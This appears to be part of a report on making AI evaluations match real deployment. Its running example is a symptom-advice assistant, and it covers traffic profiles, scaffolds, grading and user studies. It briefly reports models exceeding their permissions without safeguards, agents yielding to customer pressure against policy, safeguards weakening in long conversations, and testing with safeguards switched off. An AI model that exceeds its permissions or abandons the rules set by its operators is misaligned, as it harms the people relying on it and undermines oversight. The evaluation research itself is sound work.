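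They also ask evaluators to write a plan before testing begins, covering the question, the version, the intended use, the people affected, the methods and the evidence needed for a conclusion. Evaluators must record and justify any later change. Otherwise a tester who found the assistant did badly in Portuguese could quietly drop Portuguese from the claim and report a success. The company may drop Portuguese openly, but then the assistant has to stop answering in Portuguese. Mukundan and colleagues propose a similar document, a "Validity Case", which links a specific claim to its evidence, its assumptions and the uses it permits. It also sets out what the institution does if the evidence falls short, which may be to narrow the use, gather more evidence, withdraw the claim or reconsider earlier decisions.

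The six items leave out how often each kind of case occurs. Two evaluators could agree on every line of the table and still predict different failure rates if one expects 3 percent of conversations to be vaguely described emergencies and the other expects 10 percent. Engineers in two older fields have dealt with the limits of use and with how often each kind of use occurs.

### The operational design domain

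Developers of self-driving cars state the limits of use as an operational design domain. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) defines it as the operating conditions engineers designed a driving system for, including restrictions on place, time of day and environment. Standardland's *ODD* gives the example of a vehicle that drives itself only within a defined area, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour.

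Under guidance from the University of York, an autonomous vehicle must operate safely inside its stated domain, detect when the domain's conditions no longer hold, and then reach a safe state, for instance by handing control to a human driver. A developer that cannot show the vehicle is safe within the domain may have to restrict the domain further. A United Nations forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The draft rules emphasized defining the domain, as the law firm Sidley explained in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

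*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) extends the idea to AI in general. Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design for particular conditions, and no standard procedure exists for certifying a "generic" vehicle. Khlaaf argues that assessing a general-purpose model for every conceivable task is just as unworkable, and asks for a separate risk assessment of each intended application. Khlaaf proposes describing the application, the people involved, the parts of the system through which harm could arise, protected characteristics such as age and language, and the assets at stake.

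*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) applies the concept to AI agents and treats all further guarantees as void once an agent leaves its domain. The domain depends on what the agent is allowed to do as well as what it is able to do. For example, a robot may be able to cross a crowded hospital corridor at an hour when the hospital does not allow it to.

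Such limits are hard to enforce in open-ended chat. A car can stay off roads outside its mapped area, but a chatbot's users can type anything. *Road Vehicles*, an international standard, describes the domain of a car that can drive itself everywhere as "unlimited", and a general chatbot's domain is much the same. Giving the chatbot a narrow purpose may not help much. *OffTopicEval* (2025) tested whether models assigned a specific job turned away requests outside it, and even the best were far from reliable. Adding reminders to the prompt improved the results substantially.

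If the assistant answers questions about medicine doses, those questions are part of its deployment even though the company's written conditions exclude them. The company can block them and test the block, or include them in the claim. Detecting a difficult case is harder still. A car's sensors can register heavy rain, but a person who describes a heart attack as "feeling a bit off" gives the assistant little reason to hand the conversation to a human.

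### The operational profile

A design domain lists conditions without their frequencies. Software reliability engineers add the frequencies in an operational profile, which is a complete list of the operations a system performs, with the probability of each. John Musa, one of the field's founders, explains the method in StickyMinds' *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*. To draw up the list, engineers first identify who or what starts the operations. *How is an Operational Profile Developed?* (1999), a slide from Musa's teaching material, lists the possible initiators as types of customer and user, external systems such as the telephone network, and the system itself.

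Musa's example is a service that forwards calls and faxes to a number the subscriber chooses. Fax processing made up 17 percent of use, so it received 17 percent of the 500 test cases, or 85. Within each operation, the testers then chose cases with equal probability from groups of inputs that the software processed differently, such as local and long-distance numbers.

Frequencies matter because some faults almost never cause a failure. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once every 5,000 years. A tester who counted faults would fix 100 of these before a single fault that causes a failure every five years, even though fixing the 100 would prevent only 0.02 failures a year and fixing the one would prevent 0.2.

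A language model's overall score likewise depends on how often each kind of task occurs. In the experiments of Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, which Zhao also describes, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9 percent on one reading test and 55.2 percent on another. The same model's simple weighted average would be about 84 percent if 80 percent of a user's tasks resembled the easier test and the rest resembled the harder one, and about 62 percent if those proportions were reversed.

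Allocating safety tests strictly in proportion to how often each case occurs in use can leave too few tests where the danger is greatest. The vaguely described emergencies would get only 15 of 500 test cases, and even if the system answered all 15 correctly, its failure rate in such emergencies could still be up to 18 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Musa adjusts the frequencies for critical operations. Zhao points out that testers may run failure-prone cases more often than they occur in use, provided they weight the results back to the true frequencies.

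An operational profile is also hard to write for open-ended chat. A telephone service performs a limited number of operations, and its engineers know which inputs follow the same path through the code. Nobody can list everything people ask a chatbot, and two requests with the same meaning may get different answers. Zhao cites an experiment in which changing a prompt's format but not its meaning shifted the accuracy of an older model, LLaMA-2-13B, by up to 76 percentage points. Evaluators therefore need to test more than one wording of each question and to know which wordings people use.

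Long conversations are a further problem because later messages depend on earlier answers. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues assume that every task starts in a fresh session with no memory of earlier tasks, and say their model does not suit long contexts or agents. The model would suit short questions to the assistant better than long conversations with it.

### Choosing factors and dividing the traffic

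Since no one can list every request, evaluators group them. A stratum is a group of deployment cases that share the same values of the important factors, which are those that affect the failure rate. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) groups requests by features that predict difficulty, such as the type of task and the evidence available, so that requests within a group are similarly difficult.

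The company can start with a long list of factors that might matter, such as language, length of conversation, clarity of the description, the patient's age, whether the user is asking for someone else, and the time of day. It can then describe the same illnesses to the assistant repeatedly, changing one factor at a time, and keep the factors that change how often the advice is dangerous. A small trial can miss a real difference, so a factor that doctors have good reason to worry about should stay on the list even if the trial shows no difference.

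Usage data can suggest conditions to include in the claim, but it cannot show that they affect the assistant's behavior. In *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), conversations about health, fitness, beauty and self-care were among the longest, averaging 3.13 turns, compared with 1.35 for translation. An evaluator who tested the assistant only on single questions would therefore miss a common kind of use. The company has to test separately whether the advice gets worse as a conversation goes on.

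Every conversation must belong to exactly one stratum, or the shares will not add up to 100 percent. A vaguely described emergency in Spanish, for example, could count under "other languages" or "vaguely described emergencies". The company first separates out all vaguely described emergencies, whatever their language or length, then the remaining conversations in other languages, and then divides the remaining English ones by length.

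Using more strata makes the cases within each one more alike but requires more tests, so the company can merge strata with similar failure rates. It should keep a small stratum separate if failures there are more frequent or more serious. The vaguely described emergencies have their own row for this reason, even though they make up only 3 percent of cases.

A deployment weight is the share of use that falls in a stratum. If the company has a representative log, it can estimate the weights by counting. For example, if 30 of 1,000 independent conversations involve vaguely described emergencies, the estimated weight of that stratum is 3 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 2 to 4 percent.

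A stratum that is absent from a small log may still have a nonzero weight. *More Agents, More Reliable?* uses a statistical model that gives a range, not a single estimate. If a stratum accounts for *m* of the *M* conversations in a log, the probability that the next conversation belongs to it lies between *m*/(*M* + *s*) and (*m* + *s*)/(*M* + *s*), where *s* sets how much influence prior assumptions have. If a log of 50 conversations contains no vaguely described emergencies and *s* is 2, the range is 0 to 3.8 percent.

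Counting assumes that someone can tell which stratum a conversation belongs to. Language and length are easy to see in a log, but a vaguely described emergency looks like a vaguely described minor complaint until someone learns what was wrong with the patient. The weight of the most dangerous stratum is the hardest to estimate, because the company would have to follow up with a sample of users or obtain medical records.

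### Where the weights come from

A product specification, available before anyone uses the product, lists what the company designed the assistant to do. Musa notes that the business case for a new product usually has to estimate how much people will use each function. These expectations come from people who want the product to succeed, so they probably leave out misuse and off-topic questions, and may assume that patients describe their symptoms clearly.

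Logs from a pilot or an earlier version show what people did, but only for the people and conversations they include. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations to forecast how a new model would behave. It used only conversations whose users allowed this use, and left out temporary chats, business accounts and anything with a file attached. A health company that applied the same filters could miss users who chose a temporary chat to ask about an embarrassing symptom or attached a photograph of a rash.

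Logs also go out of date. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot in 2024 and took daily samples of all conversations. Over six months, simple factual lookups fell from 62.4 to 49.2 percent of tasks. Individual users hardly changed their habits, and most of the shift came from new users who behaved differently from the early ones. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) puts more emphasis on change within individuals and describes participants who moved on to sensitive topics such as health over time. In either case, a pilot with early adopters could understate how many people will later ask the assistant about serious medical problems.

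Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from a long period and later concluded that the most recent ones might have been a better choice. Slightly old logs can still be useful. For one release, Williams and colleagues estimate that their predicted rates would have been off by at most a factor of about 2.5 if their test environment had matched the real product perfectly.

AI companies also publish studies of how people use their products. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) classified a representative sample of consumer conversations, which numbered 1.5 million according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues consider the data the most comprehensive of its kind and similar to an operational profile. But the study's categories are broad, and a few cover nearly 80 percent of conversations. The study can show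 how popular a subject is among ChatGPT users, but not how often people who use a symptom checker describe an emergency vaguely.

The public dataset LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations with 25 models, from users at up to 210,000 IP addresses, according to *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026). *RAW* (2026) reports that the conversations took place between April and August 2023 on a research demonstration site where users picked a model from a list. The release has no timestamps or user identifiers, so nobody can tell whether similar questions came from many people or from one. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reports that many users came to compare models, which made their conversations shorter and produced more odd cases and badly defined tasks.

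WildChat is closer to everyday use. Its creators offered free access to OpenAI's models through the website Hugging Face in exchange for users' agreement to share their conversations. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) describes a notice warning users that their conversations may become public. People with a private medical worry may therefore go elsewhere. Hicke and Tomlinson compared WildChat with Bing Copilot and found that WildChat had far too many expert users and many automated requests built from identical templates. They warn against treating it as typical.

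A third dataset, *ShareChat* (2025), collects conversations that users chose to share through public links. The users did not know that researchers would study these conversations, but they probably shared only ones they found valuable or suitable for others to see.

Public data can still help outsiders without access to company logs. Williams and colleagues found that WildChat predicted misbehavior in ChatGPT less well than OpenAI's own logs did, but was still informative. For the symptom-advice assistant, such datasets are useful for learning how people phrase medical questions, including phrasings the company's doctors would not think of, but they are a poor source for the 3 percent.

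### Before launch

A company with no logs can look for a similar service. Musa recommends starting with data from a previous release or a comparable system, then using the business case, then data collected in the field, and finally reasonable estimates. The symptom-advice company might use records from a telephone nurse line, which include what callers said and sometimes what turned out to be wrong with them. But callers differ from app users, and a nurse draws out details that a person typing alone may never mention. A small pilot in which doctors check the advice before users see it would show how people write to the assistant itself.

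Musa argues that even a profile with errors is far better than none. That is sound advice for dividing up tests but riskier for a safety claim, because an error in the weight of one small but dangerous stratum can move the predicted failure rate across the limit. Zhao suggests using a set or range of plausible profiles where precise frequencies are not defensible. The company would then write down the lowest and highest weight it considers plausible for each stratum, with the source and date of each estimate. It would claim a failure rate of at most 1 percent only if the claim holds for the least favorable combination of weights within these ranges that adds up to 100 percent.

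## Tasks and system set-up: testing the work the model will do

The company with the symptom-advice assistant now has a written claim, with a named version, a description of the users and a rough breakdown of the traffic. It still has to build a test that reproduces those conditions. A test with the right medical questions can still mislead if the model runs without its usual instructions, has longer to reason than the product allows, or the grader is more lenient than a doctor would be.

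Testers should compare eight features of the evaluation and the deployment, including the system prompt and the scaffold. The system prompt is the set of standing instructions a company gives a model before each conversation, and the scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts.

| Feature | The assistant in use | A test that would not match |
|---|---|---|
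| Content | Symptoms in the user's own words | Exam questions with four options |
| Length | Short questions and long conversations | One question and one answer each time |
| Tools | None | Web search |
| Scaffold | An app that keeps the whole conversation | A fresh session for every message |
| System prompt | The company's instructions | No instructions |
| Safeguards | Filters on | Filters off |
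| Computing budget | A few seconds per answer | Several minutes per answer |
| Standard of success | Doctors who know the diagnosis would not expect serious harm | The answer mentions seeing a doctor |

These mismatches can make the test easier or harder than real use. Web search could help the model, while a fresh session for every message would hide what the patient said earlier. The company has to measure the net effect, and the most direct way is to send the test cases through the released app as user messages.

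If that is too slow for the whole test, testers can run most cases on a copy of the system and send a random 50 through both the copy and the app. They should also run the copy twice, because a model's answers vary between runs. Even if the verdict is the same in all 50 cases, the set-up could still change it in up to about 6 percent of cases, at 95 percent confidence. That is well above the company's 1 percent limit on dangerous advice, so a check of this size can reliably detect only large mismatches.

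### Where the tasks come from

Testers can sample real tasks, ask experts to write new ones, or adapt an existing benchmark.

Real tasks come closest to deployment in content and wording, but they are hard to score. Doctors can mark advice as dangerous only if they know what was wrong with the patient, and the company will usually know this only for people who later saw a doctor. A test built from those conversations alone would leave out people who stayed home, including anyone who stayed home because of bad advice.

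For *Research Update* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, took 18 real issues (requests for a fix or a new feature) from two open-source software projects. It chose only issues for which the original programmer had written automatic tests, and it notes that such issues may be more clearly defined than most. So even a sample of real work may not represent deployment once testers have filtered it for tasks they can score. Testers should record which tasks they dropped and why.

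The answers to real tasks may also be public. The researchers had to exclude several runs in which the agent found the human programmer's solution on the code-sharing site GitHub.

Experts can write tasks before a product has any users, and they can write as many as they like about rare emergencies. They also know the right answer, because they start from the diagnosis. But their wording can be less realistic, because a doctor may describe a heart attack far more clearly than a patient would. The company can ask doctors to choose the illness and write the correct advice, and ask pilot users to word the questions.

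An adapted benchmark usually costs least and allows comparison with other models, but somebody else chose its tasks for another purpose. Caban cites an analysis in which researchers sorted 194,955 benchmark questions by the capabilities that matter under the European Union's AI Act. Of the relevant coverage, 61.6 percent concerned the tendency to make things up and 31.2 percent concerned reliable performance. None concerned evading human oversight or self-replication, so an evaluator making a claim about either would have found nothing in that collection to adapt.

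Benchmarks also contain faulty tasks. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real programming issues. For each one, the model receives the code before the fix and a description of the problem, as a project's maintainer would. The research group Epoch AI considers this set-up realistic but estimates that 5 to 10 percent of the tasks are flawed. The share is much higher in τ-Bench Airline, where an agent deals with a simulated customer who wants to change a booking or get a refund. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* reports errors or ambiguities in 25 of the benchmark's 50 tasks. In some, the answer marked correct broke the airline's policy, and in others the database contained mistakes.

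The team measured how often agents solved a task in all five attempts. Removing the faulty tasks raised the average over 13 models from 20.8 to 40.0 percent. Reviewers don't fully agree about which tasks are faulty, though. A separate team at Amazon reached the same verdict on 41 of the 50 tasks.

For the assistant, it makes sense to take the common cases from the pilot and have doctors write the vaguely described emergencies using patients' own phrases. A public benchmark would then serve only for comparison with other models.

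A model's success on a hard task is weaker evidence that it can do an easier one than the same success would be for a person. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the abilities of leading systems as "jagged", since a system may answer expert-level science questions and still miscount the objects in a picture or fail to recover from a basic mistake in a long piece of work. Testers therefore have reason to include a kind of task even when the model has already managed something harder.

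### How closely benchmark prompts resemble real use

Kaur measured how much two well-known safety benchmarks, AdvBench (520 prompts) and HarmBench (400 prompts), differ from ordinary use. Both test whether a model will produce harmful answers. Kaur used two measures of similarity to compare their prompts with 9,089 user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

The first measure, TF-IDF, turns each text into a list of numbers, one for each word. A word gets a higher number if the text repeats it and a lower one if most other texts also contain it. On the usual scale, two texts score close to 1 if they use the same distinctive words in similar proportions, and 0 if they share no words. The second measure uses a neural network that assigns similar numbers to sentences with similar meanings, so it can connect "my chest feels tight" with "pressure across the ribs"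 even though they share no words.

The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. By the word measure, their similarity was 0.18 to one another and 0.057 to the real queries. By the meaning measure, it was 0.19 and 0.055.

Part of this gap is unsurprising, because the benchmark prompts all concern harm, whereas ordinary queries range over homework, recipes and everything else, and probably have little in common with one another. Kaur also found, on further measures of distance, that AdvBench and HarmBench were about as far from each other as from the real queries. A model that passes both has therefore passed two different tests, neither of which resembles ordinary use.

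These results don't show whether the benchmarks resemble real attacks. LMSYS-Chat-1M mostly records ordinary use, and if one message in 10,000 were a serious attack, a sample of 9,089 would contain about one. A benchmark of harmful requests should differ from ordinary traffic, because its designers wanted it to resemble attacks. It could be far from the 9,089 queries and very close to what attackers write, or far from both. Researchers would need a large collection of real attacks to find out. Kaur knows of no public one and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the existing benchmarks.

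The company can learn more by applying the same measures to individual pilot messages, because an average can hide a gap. For each message, a program can find the most similar test case, and testers can then read the messages whose closest match is least similar. If many of these come from parents asking about a baby's fever, the test needs cases about babies. Word similarity can mislead, since "I have chest pain" and "I have no chest pain" look almost identical, so someone has to read the messages as well as sort them.

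### Scaffold and computing budget

A model's score also depends on the software around it and on how much computing the testers allow. Much of the evidence comes from logs. A log records what an agent received, each step it took and how the grader marked the result. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* draws on hundreds of them, and on published reports from testing organizations, to identify four threats to external validity:

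- Small changes to the prompt, scaffold or budget can reverse a result.
- One recurring obstacle, such as a pop-up window or a check that the visitor is human, can hold an agent back in deployment however much its other skills improve.
- An agent can make progress on a hard task that never appears in the final score.
- The score can ignore qualities that users need, such as code that other people can read and maintain.

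The researchers collected documented cases but did not count how often each problem occurs. An evaluator can use the list to decide where to look, but not to estimate the size of the error.

One team raised performance on a cybersecurity test by 10 percent by installing software packages that the standard scaffold lacked. Epoch AI found that better scaffolds improved results on SWE-bench by up to 20 percent. In another set of cybersecurity tests, performance kept rising as the budget grew to 50 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Each tenfold increase in the budget added roughly the same amount, so a test that stopped at 500,000 tokens would have missed two of these gains.

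Evaluators should give the assistant the few seconds per answer that the app allows. But to claim that a model cannot carry out a cyberattack, they need to test it with the budget of a determined attacker, which may be far larger than the average user's.

The largest recent differences come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, in which players must work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results from September 2026 for one model with two scaffolds. The standard scaffold carries forward only the notes the model saves. The provider adapter also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and compresses long histories to fit the context window. Testers also varied the reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts.

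| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

More effort raised the score by 24 points with the standard scaffold but made almost no difference with the adapter, because the model was already scoring close to the maximum. An evaluator who had varied effort only with the adapter would have concluded that effort doesn't matter. Testing one factor at a time can miss such interactions, so testers should try the combinations that users will have.

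*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) notes that a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100 percent in November 2026, but only with a special set-up. On the standard set-up it scored 70.3 percent, according to ARC Prize figures that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quoted that month. Changing the scaffold therefore raised the same model's score on the same benchmark by almost 30 points.

The choice of set-up can change which model looks better. On the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had an official score of 7.8 percent, compared with 30.2 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports the effect of turning on retained reasoning and compression, which the company also uses in ChatGPT and in its programming tool Codex. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives the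 new score as 38.3 percent. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, and the new one isn't directly comparable with the official one because it comes from the public tasks. François Chollet, who devised the benchmark, accepted that developers might use different settings "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported."

The right scaffold depends on the purpose of the evaluation. The standard one shows how models compare under equal conditions, while the adapter better predicts how a product that retains its reasoning will perform. If the games had tested a dangerous skill, an evaluator who used only the standard scaffold would have badly underestimated what the product's users could do.

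### Safeguards and instructions

Whether to leave the safeguards on also depends on the claim. A test with the safeguards on shows what ordinary users will experience, but testers have to switch them off to learn what the model could do for someone who got past them. METR (2026) received both the final model and a "railfree" version for its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, along with a guide that helps outside assessors set up the Codex scaffold. This is a good arrangement because outsiders often cannot reproduce a developer's product on their own.

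Readers have to check whether a published figure describes the model alone or the model with its production safeguards. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, mentions a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task exceeds its permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time "without production safeguards", and GPT-6 Astra never did. The 48 percent is evidence about the older model's tendencies, but it is not the rate for customers, because their version had safeguards.

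Instructions can also conflict. In one case from the log-analysis research, the benchmark's prompt instructed the agent to withhold an answer when unsure, while the scaffold's prompt encouraged it to return as much as possible, and accuracy fell. The company would create a similar conflict if it ran a benchmark that requires a one-letter answer on an assistant whose system prompt requires follow-up questions. A poor score would then reflect the conflict rather than the advice patients would get.

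### What counts as success

A test can match the deployment in every other way and still apply the wrong standard. METR has studied this in software development, where automatic tests check whether code works but a project's maintainers decide whether to accept it.

In the 2025 study, METR had an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt the 18 issues. Its code passed the original programmers' tests 38 percent of the time, plus or minus 19 points. The researchers reviewed 15 of the submissions by hand, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to use. All four passing submissions lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor formatting. The researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair each one, about a third of the time the original programmers had spent on the whole job. Both projects are large and have strict standards, so a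 smaller project might have accepted some of this code.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) is a larger study in which four real maintainers from three projects judged 296 AI-written code changes for 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. Five models from 2024 and 2025 wrote the 296 changes, 265 of which had passed the automatic tests.

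Maintainers can be strict or inconsistent, so the researchers also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted in the past. The maintainers approved only 68 percent of these. The researchers divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so a model with 34 percent approval would get an adjusted score of 50 percent. After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were still about 24 percentage points below those from the automatic tests. The maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

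The study does not show that the models were unable to write acceptable code. Each had a single attempt, whereas a human programmer would get comments and try again. The researchers expect that better prompting would fix many of the problems. A company whose programmers review the agent's work and send it back for changes might get better results than the maintainers' verdicts suggest. Newer models may also do better.

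Automatic tests can also be too strict. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, tests from open-source projects may accept only the particular fix that the original programmer had in mind. METR checked 31 changes that had failed the automatic tests and found a wrongly rejected change in only one of 27 issues. In these three projects, at least, the tests were much more often too lenient than too strict.

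The assistant's graders could make the same kind of error. An automatic rule might pass any answer that mentions an ambulance, including one that advises waiting until morning and calling an ambulance if the pain gets worse. The company can have doctors grade a random sample of the answers that passed, without showing them the automatic verdict. It should mix in some answers that other doctors have already approved, as METR did with the human-written code, to learn how often doctors reject good advice.

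### Long conversations

In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. A test of single questions cannot detect this weakening, and a quarter of the assistant's traffic is long conversations in English.

Users in a long conversation can also argue, as when a patient who doesn't want to go to hospital insists three times that it is only indigestion. The log-analysis researchers checked whether agents gave in to this kind of pressure in 13 of the sound τ-Bench Airline tasks, in which the simulated customer had instructions to keep pressing for something the airline's policy forbids. A language model read the logs and marked each case in which the agent gave in and granted an improper refund, credit or upgrade. Two older models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo, had about the same overall score, so an airline that compared only those scores would not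 have seen that GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in.

Thirteen tasks give only rough rates, and because all of them were conversations, the results cannot separate the effect of length from the effect of pressure. To separate them, the company can run a paired test that presents the same illness once in the first message, once after twenty messages about other matters, and once with a user who keeps objecting to the advice. If the advice is safe in the first version and dangerous in the second, and repeated runs give the same result, length is the likely cause.

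The user's side of these conversations can come from a fixed script or a second language model. A script costs little to run, but its later messages may not fit the assistant's replies. A model can respond to what the assistant says, but the choice of model affects the result. Caban cites a study in which agents' success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The simulated customers were also more polite than real people and asked more questions. The company should therefore try at least two simulators and compare some of their conversations with real ones from the pilot.

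### Signs that task coverage is missing

An evaluator can find signs of most gaps in task coverage in a day or two, before paying for a larger test. The sample sizes below are suggestions.

| Sign | Cheapest check |
|---|---|
| Nobody can explain how the tasks were chosen | Ask for the sources, the filters and a list of rejected tasks |
| Users raise subjects that no test case covers | Match 200 recent messages to their nearest test cases and read the 20 worst matches |
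| Every test case is a single question | Compare the number of messages per conversation in the test and in the logs, then rerun 20 cases late in a long conversation |
| Testers used a developer interface, not the product | Run 50 random cases through both |
| Many runs stop at a time or token limit | Count them, and rerun 20 with ten times the limit |
| The result comes from one scaffold or one simulated user | Rerun 20 cases with another |
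| Nearly every model fails the same task, and better models fail it more often | Read the task and its official answer for mistakes |
| Only a program or a language model graded the answers | Have an expert grade 30 of the passes without seeing the first verdict |

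## Population: testing with the people who will use the model

A test can use the right tasks, the released app and strict graders, and still involve the wrong people. Suppose the symptom-advice assistant tells someone with a fever to rest, drink water and see a doctor if the fever lasts three days. This is reasonable advice for most healthy adults, but it could be fatal for someone having chemotherapy, because the treatment weakens the immune system and a fever may be the first sign of an infection that needs hospital treatment within hours.

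The company has to decide which groups of users to test separately. A group needs its own test if its members are likely to get different answers, use the answers differently, or suffer more from a bad one. Expertise matters because a nurse knows which symptoms to mention and may notice a wrong answer. Vulnerability matters because the same mistake does more harm to someone who is pregnant, lives alone or cannot afford a taxi to the hospital. Safeguards may also be weaker for people who write in Portuguese than in English. Intent matters too, since a few users will try to get something the company has decided to withhold, such as advice on doses.

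### Users and prompts

Most evaluations sample prompts, the messages a model receives. A good sample of prompts can be a poor sample of the people who send them, and vice versa.

Suppose the company tests 1,000 conversations from 50 pilot users, 20 from each. Each person has a habitual way of describing symptoms, so one person's conversations tend to succeed or fail together. With *m* conversations per person and a correlation of *r* between them, the sample carries about as much information as 1,000 / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) independent conversations. If *m* is 20 and *r* is 0.2, that is about 208. Evaluators should therefore report the number of people as well as the number of conversations.

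Prompts written by experts have a further problem. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) points out that a benchmark case usually presents the relevant facts already selected and in order. Patients seldom do this, and much of a medical interview consists of turning their account into something a doctor can act on. The paper calls the difference between a patient's account and a benchmark case the "preformulation gap".

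### When the public used the models

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) compared models working alone with people using the same models. A team led from the University of Oxford ran the experiment in autumn 2024, released a preprint in April 2025, and published the study in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and revised them until they agreed on the right level of care for each. The five levels went from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain each scenario.

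The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups, each similar in make-up to the national population. Three groups used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group could use anything they would normally use at home, and most chose a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Participants handled up to two scenarios each, until every group had produced 600 responses. For each scenario, they chose a level of care and named the conditions they had considered.

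| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using any of the three | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Control group | Higher than people using a model | No significant difference |

The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher in the control group than among people using a model, which implies that slightly under half of the control group named one. People chose care equally badly with and without a chatbot, and tended to underestimate how serious the illness was. Without a control group, the researchers would have known that people using chatbots made many mistakes, but not that they would have made about as many without a chatbot.

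Information was lost both from user to model and from model to user. The models named a relevant condition in about 69 percent of conversations, compared with 95 percent when they received the full scenario. The researchers read 30 of the conversations. Sixteen began with an incomplete description, and the user added more symptoms later in only seven of those. Some users also asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model could answer.

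The second loss was larger. Participants repeated a relevant condition only about half the time when the model mentioned one, even assuming that every correct answer came from the model. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34 percent were correct. Participants listed 1.33, of which 39 percent were correct, so they were hardly better than chance at picking the correct suggestions.

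The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. The chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Exam questions did not reveal any of this. The team scored the models on 236 MedQA questions about the same illnesses. MedQA is a benchmark that uses medical licensing exams. In several cases a model scored above 80 percent on the questions while the people using it scored below 20 percent on the matching scenario.

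The symptom-advice company's claim, which limits how often the assistant gives dangerous advice, could have the same problem. The assistant could stay within that limit even if patients misread good advice and stayed at home. To claim that patients make safe decisions, the company has to record what they decide.

The study has limits too. Participants read about an illness rather than having one, so they felt no pain or fear. They also had a written description to copy from, which may have made their task easier than a real patient's. The 2,400 responses covered only ten illnesses, so the averages could be quite different for another ten.

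### Newer models

All three models are now old, and Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether better models would help real users or only widen the gap. No one seems to have published a repeat of the experiment with newer models and members of the public. Most later evidence comes from models working alone.

*ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* tested 16 versions of ChatGPT on 45 cases, ten times each. The best version was right 78 percent of the time, and newer versions were no better overall, though they slightly outperformed laypeople. A more recent comparison, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, tested three models on patients' questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 did best, but all three sometimes understated the urgency, particularly in the most dangerous cases.

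Newer models may be better at drawing information out of people. According to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), OpenAI provided data showing that its current models were about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question as the earlier version. Follow-up questions address the incomplete descriptions, but a user can still ignore the model's answer.

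Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that doctors watched every conversation and never had to stop one for safety reasons, although they corrected or added to as many as six. With no stops in 98 conversations, the true rate of safety stops could still be as high as about 3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The study took place at one hospital, had no comparison group, and relied on doctors who will not be present when someone uses a chatbot at home.

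### Simulated users

Human studies take weeks, so many evaluators have a second language model play the user. Bean and colleagues checked whether simulated users would have predicted their results. They told GPT-4o to act as a patient without medical knowledge and ran 300 conversations on the same ten scenarios.

The simulated patients did much better than people, choosing the right level of care 57 percent of the time and naming a relevant condition 61 percent of the time. They also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right level of care or all ten chose the wrong one, while real participants disagreed with one another about the same scenario.

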